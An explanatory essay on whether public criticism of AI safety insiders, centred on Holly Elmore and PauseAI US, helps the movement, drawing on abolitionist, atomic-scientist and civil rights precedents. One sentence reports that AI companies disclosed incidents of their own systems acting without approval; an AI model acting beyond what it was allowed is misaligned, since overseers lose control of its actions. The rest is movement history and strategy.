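# Whether dissenting insiders and critics of allies help the AI safety movement

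## What the dispute is about

The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, funders, campaigners and company staff who want to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. Some members work for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Others think that nobody who takes the danger seriously should work there, and they publicly criticize people by name for doing so. In mid-2026, Liron Shapira focused this disagreement on Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an episode of his interview show Doom Debates. He asked whether her approach damages relationships for little benefit, or whether the movement needs "a moral conscience" to point out moral failings that everyone else ignores.

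A moral conscience, in this sense, is someone who tells a movement's members that they are failing its stated values. Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, was doing this before Shapira gave the role that name. When Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at a large grantmaking organisation, announced that he was joining the AI company Anthropic, her one-word comment was "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*, a question-and-answer piece of December 2025.

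The question divides even people who agree with Elmore about AI. Shapira, the host, belongs to PauseAI US. He told her that if she says ten things against somebody, he will usually find two or three good points that nobody else is making. He also told her that she should not guess in public at what people are thinking.

### The parties

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also employ many of the people who study how to make AI safe, largely for practical reasons. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, which no university can afford, and many researchers feel that they have to be in industry to work on the best systems. Some company staff, however, told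 the reporter that they had little more access than academics do. Working in industry also has drawbacks, and one former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through research papers for anything unflattering.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces it to the charity evaluator GiveWell, which two financial professionals launched in 2007, and to a pledge two years later to give a tenth of one's income to fight global poverty. Its members later took up catastrophic risks, including AI, and funded and staffed much of the early work on AI safety. By Transformer's count, the biggest EA funder in the field, Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), had put more than $205 million into AI safety in about two years. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's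 main funder.

The rationalist community, which is hard to separate from EA, grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and gathers on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to build superintelligence, and it turned to the danger only later. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide published in September 2026, lists Yudkowsky as an effective altruist and counts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as aligned with EA, though Amodei says he is not part of the movement.

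Some campaigners want a pause, meaning a halt to the development of more capable AI, usually by law or treaty. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in May 2023, and two years later it counted over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. PauseAI US is a separate body with different leaders and a different approach, as two of PauseAI's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, point out in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US after a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause, because she saw an approach that nobody was trying, according to her profile on Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* page. Its volunteers lobby elected officials for an international treaty. These groups are small. A march on AI companies in San Francisco in March 2026, at which Elmore spoke, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people,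 by the estimate in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

The dispute is among people who mostly share the fear that AI could cause human extinction. It does not include people who want AI to advance faster or those who regard talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms, because both groups disagree with the whole movement.

### Why the criticism falls on friends

Transformer reported that it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a frontier developer. Holden Karnofsky is the usual example. He co-founded GiveWell, ran Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. He once shared a home with Dario Amodei and married Amodei's sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president. *We're not ready*, his 2023 post on whether to pause AI, disclosed the marriage and the financial interest in Anthropic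 and OpenAI that came with it. The organisations that check on the companies have similar ties. A founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, came from the companies whose models it tests.

Elmore came out of this world too. She used to work for a research group whose main client was Open Philanthropy. She wrote in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that the topic was painful because she had opened her heart to effective altruists as fellow travellers who could share her moral burden. The people she attacks for taking jobs at Anthropic are people she knows, or friends of people she knows, and some of them have a say over the grants that campaigners like her apply for.

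Each side can use these ties as evidence. A critic can say that someone whose spouse works at a company, or who owns shares in it, is badly placed to judge it, and that people who depend on the same few funders will hesitate to object. Transformer's sources mostly thought that people handled such conflicts in good faith, though the reporter added that the ties at least create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The critic's opponent can answer that people in such a small group must keep working together after the argument, so insults do more harm than they would among strangers.

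People also disagree about whether the targets are allies. Elmore told Shapira that by "AI safety" she means not building the machine until elected governments know how to control it, while Anthropic's safety staff mean arriving safely in an age of very powerful AI. If she is right, she has no alliance with them to damage. But that would settle the dispute by definition. It is better to call someone an ally if they claim to share the critic's goal, even if the critic rejects the claim, and then to look at what happens when the critic attacks them.

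### Three different acts

People use "calling out" to mean at least three kinds of conduct, which differ in what the speaker knows, what the speaker risks and who is listening, but they argue about it as if it were one thing.

An employee can object from inside, which the economist Albert Hirschman called voice, as opposed to exit. The employee knows a good deal and keeps access to internal discussions, but risks their career, and the public may never hear of the objection. Elmore suspects that some of Anthropic's public gestures, such as its statements about the option of a pause, are meant to calm uneasy staff. This is a guess, but if it is right, objecting from inside influences the company at least a little, which is in some tension with her advice to staff to leave.

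An employee can also resign and speak out, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. Someone who does this loses their inside access all at once, but gains attention and a credibility that is hard to fake, because they have given something up. Employees who resign to speak out and those who stay and object are both dissenting insiders.

Elmore is a critic of allies, meaning someone outside an organisation who publicly criticises people or groups in the same movement. She has no inside knowledge of the company, but she also has no job there to lose and can keep criticising for years. Some of the harm falls on other people, since a stranger may confuse her organisation with others that have nearly the same name.

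A person can approve of one of these acts and dislike another. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter on AI and puts the chance of catastrophe at about 70%. Elmore publicly criticised him for his enthusiasm about Anthropic's products, and Shapira recalls him objecting that the amount of criticism was out of proportion to his role. In the autumn of 2026, Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* defended people who quit AI companies and raise the alarm. It was a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had coined SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") for the view that companies, their employees and whole countries should stop regardless of what their rivals do. Mowshowitz thinks quitting loudly obviously works. That view doesn't commit him to any position on shaming those who stay, and evidence that a resignation changed minds doesn't show that Elmore's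 posts do.

### The two arguments

The case for a moral conscience is that AI companies depend on people who fear AI, both for skilled work and for a good reputation. These people share the movement's values and care what its members think of them. Polite objections do not persuade them. Elmore told Shapira that if you humbly ask whether they have considered the harm, they will reply that they have been thinking about it for ten years, and take the job. Public shame, the argument goes, persuades some of them to leave or turn the offer down. It also makes the warning more believable to outsiders, who had wondered why people who predict extinction are so friendly with the companies they expect to cause it. The movement loses little if the targets take offence, because they were never going to stop the companies anyway. *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a farewell to effective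 altruists that appears to be Elmore's, has this last premise in its title.

Opponents point out that the movement has few people and needs a lot from them. People shamed in public mostly defend themselves, and their friends take their side. A critic who guesses at motives will sometimes guess wrong, and listeners will then discount the accurate charges as well. Potential members, donors and officials see a quarrel and avoid everyone in it. The people criticised might otherwise have made AI systems safer, produced findings that campaigners could show to politicians, or come to support a pause later. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* rests on the hope that such people can be won over. Alexander's reason, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that a global pause is the best plan but probably will not happen, and that a good part of humanity's chances would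 then depend on companies whose people take safety seriously.

Every step in these two chains is a claim about what people do that someone could in principle check. The most important step in both is how much safety-minded employees change what their employers do. Driving these employees out is a disaster if they change a lot, but their hurt feelings are a minor drawback if they change almost nothing.

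Part of Elmore's position does not depend on such evidence. She thinks it is wrong to work for the companies or to defend them, and a duty to say so would remain even if nobody listened. She also admitted to Shapira that she does not claim her posts have been "totally calculated for impact". But Shapira asked about benefit, and Elmore also defends her methods by their results, so evidence could prove that defense wrong.

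### Four ways to serve the cause

A criticism can serve the cause in four ways, which do not always go together.

The most direct way criticism could help is by changing the conduct of those criticised. Someone might leave a company or turn down a job there, or the company might change a policy. It is hard to tell whether criticism caused such a change, because people rarely say that a stranger's criticism persuaded them, and companies have many reasons for what they do.

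Help can also mean public and political support: members, donations, votes and attention from legislators. Changes in this support are hard to attribute because several things tend to happen at once. In October 2026, Elmore told Shapira in *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?* that congressional offices had become far more receptive within days of Coxon's resignation. She was there, and her account of the change is credible. The cause is less certain, because in the preceding two months AI companies had also disclosed several incidents of their own systems acting without approval, according to Texas Public Radio.

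Criticism can also make the movement's beliefs more accurate. Transformer warned that funders and researchers who live and work in the same handful of buildings may mistake groupthink for truth. A critic who says what friends will not is one remedy. The same critic can also spread new errors, and Elmore told Shapira that she is willing to speculate more than the rules of debate allow.

The last issue is access and cohesion, meaning whether officials, researchers and funders will still talk to the movement and whether its members can still work together. Harsh words are only one threat to access. Fournes, who runs PauseAI, says that figures like the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from its advocacy to protect a middle-ground position, even though PauseAI is the more polite of the two organisations. Access may also be less valuable than it looks. A technical researcher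 who commented on Elmore's page found policy professionals terrified of saying "extinction risk" or "pause", and doubted that anyone would listen to them once they had power if they had never held an opinion before then.

The break between the two PauseAI organisations shows how the same call-outs could help the movement in one way and harm it in others. By the time of Elmore's October interview, PauseAI's leaders had told volunteers by email that they no longer endorsed the leadership of PauseAI US. They wrote that they were willing to point out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character. In the discussion under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a commenter summarised Elmore's defence, which included the claim that her call-outs bring in donations and recruits. If they do, that is a gain in public support. But another commenter had worried about joining PauseAI's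 British branch because they had assumed that PauseAI endorsed her approach. A third believed that anger at PauseAI US had helped to turn big funders against PauseAI too, which would be a loss of access as well as the split.

Nobody in that discussion had counted the recruits on either side. The causes are also unclear. The commenter who blamed PauseAI US for the funders' anger also said that one large funder had refused all advocacy groups, which would have excluded PauseAI regardless of Elmore's tone. A reader who replied to *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* reported giving $30,000 to PauseAI and said that some of the author's past posts had played a role. The two essays the reader named argued for public advocacy and for a pause, and were not call-outs.

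## Abolitionists, atomic scientists and civil rights leaders, 1832 to 1967

Nobody has measured how much public criticism of allies helps or hurts the AI safety movement, so this section looks at older movements that have ended. Some American abolitionists, scientists who built the atomic bomb and civil rights leaders told their own side that it was going wrong, and several of them turned out to be right.

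These cases are a selected sample, though, and probably make attacks on allies look more helpful than they are. People remember William Lloyd Garrison, Martin Luther King and, later, the AIDS campaigner Larry Kramer partly because their causes advanced. Hardly anyone remembers the critics who attacked their allies and turned out to be wrong, or who were right but wrecked a small organisation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activists attack their allies 100 times, and that 5 of the attacks help the cause, 35 harm it and 60 make no difference. If historians write about only 4 of the helpful attacks and 2 of the harmful ones, two-thirds of the attacks in the books helped, compared with 1 in 20 of all attacks.

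So the famous cases cannot show how often such criticism works. To find out, someone would have to list every objection that members of a set of organisations raised, before the outcomes were clear, and follow them all. The cases can still show how criticism helped or hurt in particular instances, and who suffered for it.

### Abolition

In 1832 the most respectable organisation for white Americans who disliked slavery was the American Colonization Society, which had been raising money since 1816 to send free Black people to Africa. Garrison, a Boston newspaper editor, had spoken in its favour in 1829 but then set out to destroy its reputation. *Thoughts on African Colonization* (1832) has a section for each of his charges, starting with the charge that the society "is pledged not to oppose the system of slavery". He also accused it of making excuses for slave owners, recognising slaves as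 property and increasing their value, according to the catalogue entry in the Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *Stone Collection*.

Supporters of the American Colonization Society replied that colonisation was the only plan on which northerners and slaveholders could agree. They said that talk of immediate freedom would scare off owners who might otherwise free people. This resembles the modern worry about alienating allies, but the allies in this case had no intention of ending slavery.

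Some important supporters of colonisation abandoned it, including Arthur Tappan, a New York silk merchant who had paid to get Garrison out of a Baltimore jail in 1830, and eventually Gerrit Smith, a rich landowner. In December 1833 Garrison and Tappan helped to found the American Anti-Slavery Society, which demanded immediate abolition, and Tappan became its president. The break with colonisation drew hostility from people who had counted as moderate opponents of slavery. In *Gentlemen of Property and Standing* (1970), the historian Leonard Richards found that supporters of colonisation were prominent in the mobs that attacked abolitionists in the 1830s. It is hard to say how much Garrison's book itself harmed him, because his newspaper had already made him notorious. In 1831 Georgia's legislature had offered a reward for his arrest.

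It is also unclear how much credit Garrison deserves. Free Black Philadelphians met to reject colonisation in January 1817, when he was eleven, and 76 pages of his book are protests by free Black people. They had stated the uncomfortable fact years earlier, and he got white reformers to listen to it. The Colonization Society was in debt by 1834, partly through its own bad management, but it carried on, and Abraham Lincoln was still promoting colonisation in 1862.

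Garrison's next fight was inside the new society, which by 1838 claimed about 250,000 members. Women did much of its work, especially collecting signatures on petitions, but had almost no part in running it. Garrison thought a movement for human equality could not treat them like this. He had also begun to denounce the churches and reject voting. When the society met in New York in May 1840, his supporters put a woman, Abby Kelley, on the business committee, and his opponents walked out.

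They moved to the basement of the same building and founded a rival, the American and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Abolitionist Movement* reports that three hundred people left besides Arthur Tappan and his brother Lewis, while Smith, a modern essayist, counts more than 450 in *The Liberty Party*. The larger figure may come from the vote against Kelley, which about 450 delegates had joined.

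Lewis Tappan objected on principle, saying that putting a woman on a committee with men was "contrary to the usages of civilized society" (quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Anti-Slavery Society*). Teach US History's *Historical Background on Antislavery* reports that his side also had a tactical objection, that "the woman question" frightened off many people who would otherwise have opposed slavery. The founders of the new society also disagreed with Garrison about opposing the institutions of government, according to the Amistad Research Center (2017). Some of them wanted to run candidates for office, which he would not do.

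Garrison kept control of the old society, but it mattered less than before. *Anti-Garrison mobocracy, and color prejudice*, from Reading Garrison's Letters, reproduces a letter in which he told his wife that hostile crowds had driven his delegates from one hall to another, angered above all by seeing Black and white friends mix as equals. University of Texas at Austin's *Divisions within the Anti-Slavery Movement* points out that no single organisation could speak for abolitionism from then on. The abolitionist Liberty Party won only about 7,000 votes in that year's presidential election, and about 62,000 four years later.

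Historians have regarded this split as damaging more often than any other case here. Gilbert Barnes, in *The Antislavery Impulse* (1933), treated Garrison as a burden on a movement that other people had built. Aileen Kraditor defended him in *Means and Ends in American Abolitionism* (1969), arguing that he wanted a society broad enough for abolitionists of every opinion and that his opponents wanted to narrow it. The cause of the decline is also uncertain. The financial panic of 1837 had ruined many donors, including the Tappans' firm for a time, and local societies had been keeping their money for local use. There was also an unintended gain. A month after the meeting, an anti-slavery convention in London refused to seat women delegates. Lucretia Mott and Elizabeth Cady Stanton met there, and in 1848 they helped to organise the women's rights convention at Seneca Falls.

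Almost everyone today would side with Garrison about Abby Kelley, but that doesn't show that the split helped abolish slavery. He could have been right about women and still have weakened the campaign to end it.

Eleven years later Frederick Douglass challenged Garrison. Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become the most famous speaker in Garrison's camp, edited his own newspaper, the *North Star*. Garrisonians held that the United States Constitution protected slavery, so that abolitionists should refuse to vote and the free states should leave the Union. At the society's annual meeting in May 1851, some members wanted the society to recommend only newspapers that took this view. In an editorial of 23 May, which Teaching American History has republished as *Change of Opinion Announced*, Douglass announced that his paper no longer qualified.

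Douglass's argument depended on how to read a legal text. According to a scholarly introduction on FromThePage, if the words counted and the framers' private intentions did not, the Constitution could be an anti-slavery document that gave the federal government power to end slavery everywhere. If the intentions counted, Garrison was right and leaving the Union was the better plan. If Douglass was correct, the Garrisonians had spent years refusing to use the most powerful tool available to them.

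By Douglass's own account, Garrison responded that there was "roguery somewhere". Douglass had predicted, in a letter to Gerrit Smith published by the Frederick Douglass Papers Project, that his old friends would attack his motives rather than his opinions. They could point out that his paper was about to merge with one that supported the Liberty Party, and that Smith, whose views he now shared, was paying for it. In *Frederick Douglass to Gerrit Smith, June 18, 1851*, Douglass complained of an attempt to "annihilate" him. In 1853 Garrison's newspaper went further and hinted at trouble in Douglass's marriage over Julia Griffiths, the Englishwoman who helped run Douglass's paper.

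Historians still discuss how far Smith's company and money influenced Douglass. But according to the introduction on FromThePage, Douglass had stopped regarding the Constitution as pro-slavery by early 1849, two years before the merger. So the Garrisonians' guess about his motives was probably wrong, or at least much too simple, and it lost them their best-known speaker. Shapira's advice to Elmore not to guess publicly what people are thinking would have helped them. It is much harder to tell whether the break helped end slavery. Slavery ended through a war and a constitutional amendment, which fits Douglass's faith in politics better than Garrison's distrust of it, but neither man had planned on the war.

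### The atomic scientists

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. He and many colleagues had come because they feared that Germany would build one first. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their own project, and he asked to leave.

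Rotblat was not free to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secret of the bomb. He showed that parts of the file were made up, but the intelligence chief still insisted on silence, and they agreed on a cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Colleagues he spoke to, both before he left and long afterwards, most often said they stayed out of curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others agreed with him that the work should stop but feared for their careers.

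Joseph Rotblat's departure changed nothing at Los Alamos, and it is hard to see how it could have. According to a 2005 notice in The New York Review of Books, officials had threatened to arrest him if he explained why he left. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History records that the United States did not let him back in until 1964 because he had been accused of spying.

The story of Rotblat's departure has also become simpler over time. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reported that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, believed the project pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with the British about French scientists who wanted to return to Paris. The head of the British team had an interest in removing anyone who was not British, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*,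 still calls the departure noble, but "far more complicated" than Rotblat's own version. The abstract of *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also reports papers that are inconsistent with parts of his account. Rotblat resigned eight or nine months after the dinner with Groves, which suggests that the news about Germany mattered more than Groves's remark.

Rotblat did influence people later, through decades of open campaigning and the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His resignation became a public example only in 1985, about forty years too late to influence the colleagues he had left.

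Leo Szilard objected to the use of the atomic bomb as an insider, while staying on the Manhattan Project. He had drafted the letter from Albert Einstein that first urged President Roosevelt to develop atomic power. In the spring of 1945 he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, who refused to pass it to President Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Szilard then wrote a petition, and in its cover letter he reminded colleagues that people blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes, and told them that they would have less excuse for staying silent (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, 1945). He first opposed any use of the bomb but softened this position over several drafts. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard,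 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had first seen detailed surrender terms and refused them.

Most of the resistance came from the military, but some came from fellow scientists. Edward Teller was going to circulate the petition at Los Alamos until J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, talked him out of it. As Teller remembered the conversation, Oppenheimer told him that scientists had "no business to meddle in political pressure of that kind" and knew too little about it. Oppenheimer and the three other scientists on an official panel had already advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

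Gest traced the petition's path in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. He had signed it as a young chemist at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and later counted about 152 signatures on three versions in the National Archives file. Szilard's colleagues had pressed him to use official channels, and he gave the papers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who passed them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed them to Groves. They reached the office of the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, on 1 August, and an aide put them in a secret file. An official wrote in a memorandum the following year that the authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had given their views through the panel, and that sending the papers on would serve "no useful purpose".

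Nichols, one of the people the dissent was aimed at, had also summarised it for the authorities in an enclosed letter, claiming that the papers generally supported the plan to use the bomb. He relied on a poll of scientists in Chicago in which 15% wanted whatever military use would end the war fastest, and 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender before full use. Nichols later added these together and reported that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. But if the 46% are grouped with those who preferred a demonstration in the United States, 72% wanted a demonstration and a chance for Japan to surrender first.

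The army kept the petition secret until 1958. An officer told Szilard in writing that publishing it might lead people to think there had been dissension on the project. Groves looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilard and found none. Less famous signers did worse. Few of them kept working on weapons, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they no longer wanted to do that work.

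Gest regretted that Truman never saw the petition, but doubted that it would have changed the decision. He agreed with the historian Barton Bernstein that the project had too much momentum by then. Szilard said in 1960 that he had not expected the petition to affect events, but had wanted the scientists to go on record. It eventually achieved that, but too late to affect the bombing of Hiroshima.

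The same people did much better a few months later. On 3 October 1945, members of Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which would have put a commission of civilian and military experts in charge of atomic energy and made breaches of secrecy punishable by prison. Many scientists thought the bill would leave the army in control and stifle their research. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how they telegraphed colleagues at other laboratories and sent representatives to Washington, where they met senators three times a week. The argument was fiercest at Los Alamos, because Oppenheimer supported the bill and many scientists there were loyal to him.

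Supporters of the bill thought that a dangerous world required strong national control, and Oppenheimer wanted Congress to act quickly. The chairman of the House committee allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October. After protests he added another, at which Szilard testified. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists women's clubs, a union federation and a farmers' organisation among the groups that joined the scientists. Truman withdrew his support for the bill by the end of November. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that favoured civilian control, and Truman signed the final version on 1 August 1946.

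The Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the campaign, claims in *Our History* that it was instrumental in passing the law. Historians mostly agree that the scientists mattered but also see other causes. McMahon, a first-term senator, saw a chance to make his name (*liminal 1946*, 2013), and Truman's own staff had found faults in the army's bill. The victory was also partial. A spy scandal in February 1946 strengthened the supporters of secrecy. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (The President and the Bomb) records that late changes added heavy punishments for revealing nuclear secrets, against the scientists' wishes. The scientists also never won international control of atomic weapons, which many of them cared about most.

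Public lobbying achieved more than the internal petition, and the petition achieved more than quiet exit, but the people involved had different aims. Rotblat did not ask anyone to change course. Szilard and his co-signers asked a president at war to hold back a new weapon three weeks before its first use. The lobbyists asked Congress to prefer one peacetime bill to another, and they had most of a year to do it and the prestige of having just built the bomb. Their success doesn't show that lobbying would have worked in July 1945, when mentioning the bomb in public was a crime.

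Szilard's petition shows that an internal objection can fail for reasons that have little to do with its merit. The petition had to pass through the people it opposed, so it failed before any senior official had weighed its argument. Employees of AI companies who raise concerns only with their managers run a similar risk, though they can resign and speak out far more freely than Rotblat could.

Oppenheimer had preferred throughout to exert influence from inside. He stopped Teller from circulating the petition, supported the army's bill, and after the war became the government's most prominent scientific adviser. In October 1949 a committee he chaired secretly advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and on 29 June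 1954 its members voted four to one not to restore it. Kenneth Nichols, who had forwarded Szilard's petition, sent the letter of charges, which listed Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb alongside his old Communist associations.

Historians disagree about which of these mattered more. The commission's majority based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations and said his advice on the bomb was not the reason. Many historians think that advice, and the personal hostility of the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, explain why his old file was reopened. Others stress that Oppenheimer had lied to security officers during the war. The law the scientists had fought for also played a part, because it required FBI investigations of people with access to nuclear secrets. Groves cited this provision in a November 1946 letter, which Wellerstein reproduces, urging the new commission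 to get rid of people with doubtful records.

Discretion gave Oppenheimer several years at the centre of policy, which Szilard never had, but it did not stop the hydrogen bomb or prevent the revocation of his security clearance in 1954. Many physicists refused to have anything to do with Teller after he testified against Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer died in 1967. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy vacated the 1954 decision on the ground that the process had been unfair.

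### Civil rights

John Lewis, the 23-year-old chairman of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), was due to speak at the March on Washington on 28 August 1963. The organisers wanted to help President Kennedy's civil rights bill through Congress. In his draft, Lewis called the bill "too little and too late" because nothing in it would protect demonstrators from the police, and he asked which side the federal government was on. He also promised that SNCC would march through the South "the way Sherman did", referring to the Union general who burned his way across Georgia, but would do so nonviolently.

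Advance copies of the speech got out the night before. Patrick O'Boyle, the Catholic archbishop of Washington, threatened to pull out of giving the opening prayer, and officials in the Kennedy administration were alarmed. Lewis agreed to changes when A. Philip Randolph, the 74-year-old trade unionist who had first planned such a march in 1941, asked him not to spoil it. Lewis and two colleagues rewrote the speech at the Lincoln Memorial after the programme had begun, and cut the reference to Sherman. Lewis now supported the bill "with great reservations", but still told the crowd that it would not protect people from police dogs and fire hoses.

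SNCC's staff resented the pressure, which added to their distrust of older leaders and white liberals. Lewis lost the chairmanship in 1966, when the organisation turned towards Black Power, but one edited speech explains very little of that. In July 1964 Congress passed a stronger law than the bill he had criticised, including a ban on discrimination in employment, but the speech is unlikely to be the reason. Lobbyists and members of a House committee had strengthened the bill in the autumn of 1963, four girls had died in the bombing of a Birmingham church, and after Kennedy's murder President Johnson made the bill his priority. Nobody knows what effect the original draft would have had. It might have lost the bill votes in Congress, or the public might soon have forgotten the paragraph that frightened the organisers.

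King had rebuked allies of his own four months earlier. On 12 April 1963, eight white clergymen in Alabama published a statement in which they called the Birmingham demonstrations "unwise and untimely" and told Black residents to rely on negotiation and the courts. Police arrested King that day. In his *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, dated 16 April, he wrote that he had almost concluded that the great obstacle to Black freedom was not the Ku Klux Klan but the white moderate, "more devoted to 'order' than to justice", who agrees with the goal but objects to the methods and always advises waiting for a better time.

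The eight men were allies in the sense that they claimed some of the same aims. In January they had publicly opposed defiance of court orders on desegregation, which took some courage in Alabama. Jonathan Bass's history of the eight, *Blessed Are the Peacemakers* (2001), describes men who were already under attack from segregationists and felt that King had treated them unfairly. Several stayed bitter. The Catholic bishop Joseph Durick later became an outspoken supporter of civil rights, which is the kind of change that defenders of moral criticism hope for, but he was only one of the eight, and his church was changing its own position at the time.

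The *Letter* is probably the best argument anyone has written for criticising moderate friends, but it reached most readers too late to have won the victory in Birmingham, which people often credit to it. Local leaders reached a settlement on 10 May, after police had turned dogs and fire hoses on marching schoolchildren in front of news cameras. Most readers first saw the *Letter* that summer, when magazines printed it. It may well have helped afterwards by giving northern churches and liberals a reason to commit themselves, but historians have trouble separating its influence from that of the photographs. The sociologist Herbert Haines later looked for effects of militancy on moderates in the movement's funding, for which figures were available.

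King's speech against the Vietnam War did him the most immediate damage. At Riverside Church in New York on 4 April 1967, he argued that the war was taking money from programmes for the poor and sending Black soldiers to die in disproportionate numbers for freedoms they lacked at home. He called his own government "the greatest purveyor of violence in the world today" and explained that he could not ask angry young men in the cities to give up violence without saying this first.

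Civil rights leaders had good reason to be dismayed. Johnson had signed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act, and they still needed his support. On 10 April the board of the NAACP, the largest civil rights organisation, called any attempt to merge the civil rights and peace movements "a serious tactical mistake". *The New York Times* said in an editorial that King had confused two separate problems and would help neither cause. *The Washington Post* wrote that he had "diminished his usefulness" to his cause, his country and his people. These critics objected to the harm they expected his speaking out to do, and hardly any of them tried to show that he was wrong about the money or the soldiers.

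They were right that the Riverside speech had a cost. King had no working relationship with Johnson afterwards, and spent his last year planning a campaign against poverty with fewer allies in government and the press. But the speech was not the only cause. Johnson had been cooling towards him since 1965, when King first criticised the war. A Gallup poll in August 1966, eight months before the speech, found that 63% of Americans already viewed King unfavourably, after riots in several cities and his campaign against segregated housing in Chicago.

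The benefit is no easier to measure. By August 1968 a majority of Americans told Gallup that sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake, but the shock of the Tet offensive that January explains more of this than anything King said. Congress passed a fair housing law in April 1968, but the final vote came six days after his assassination, so the law is weak evidence that the quarrel had done no lasting harm to civil rights legislation. In 2011 Gallup found that 94% of Americans viewed him favourably. That recovery came far too late to help him raise money or get a meeting with a president.

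## How researchers explained dissent within groups, from 1968

Several officials in Johnson's government also thought the war was a mistake, but while in office they mostly said so in private. Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, tried to explain his colleagues' silence and his own. He had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966.

### The effectiveness trap

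Some officials stayed silent out of fear. Diplomats remembered that Senate committees had attacked colleagues for their frank reports from China in the 1940s, so they were wary of describing the South Vietnamese government's weaknesses. As the war became more important, senior generalists took over the decisions and excluded the specialists, most of whom were pessimistic.

Some doubters remained, and their colleagues made them comfortable, a process Thomson called "the domestication of dissenters". Whenever the government considered escalation, it asked George Ball, the under secretary of state, to argue against it. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, and the others felt that they had given the case for peace a full hearing. The escalation then went ahead. Thomson admitted that being called his superior's "favorite dove" gave him a sense of dignity and acceptance.

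Thomson used the term "effectiveness trap" for staying silent now to keep influence for later. An official's most valuable asset is a reputation for being effective, and he protects it by choosing which decisions to oppose. He lets today's decision pass so that people will listen to him about the next one, but when that comes he has the same reason to wait. He also has a reason not to resign, because he would have no influence outside the government. Thomson suspected the problem was worse in the United States than in countries where a minister who resigns can return to a seat in parliament.

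Saving an objection for later can make sense for any single decision and still fail over a series of them. Thomson noticed that people who take part in a decision acquire a stake in it, and that the stake grows with every further decision. The later someone objects, the harder their colleagues are to persuade. In the summer of 1964, Johnson asked for the widest possible range of options on Vietnam. His advisers agreed on bombing the North and presented it alongside two alternatives that no president would have chosen. Thomson considered this the government's most important missed chance to get out.

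Bargaining from inside could also backfire. Some officials who opposed the bombing proposed sending ground troops to the South instead, so that the United States would have something to give up at a peace conference, and some military men who opposed a land war recommended air strikes. By late 1965 the United States was using both air strikes and ground troops, and there were no negotiations.

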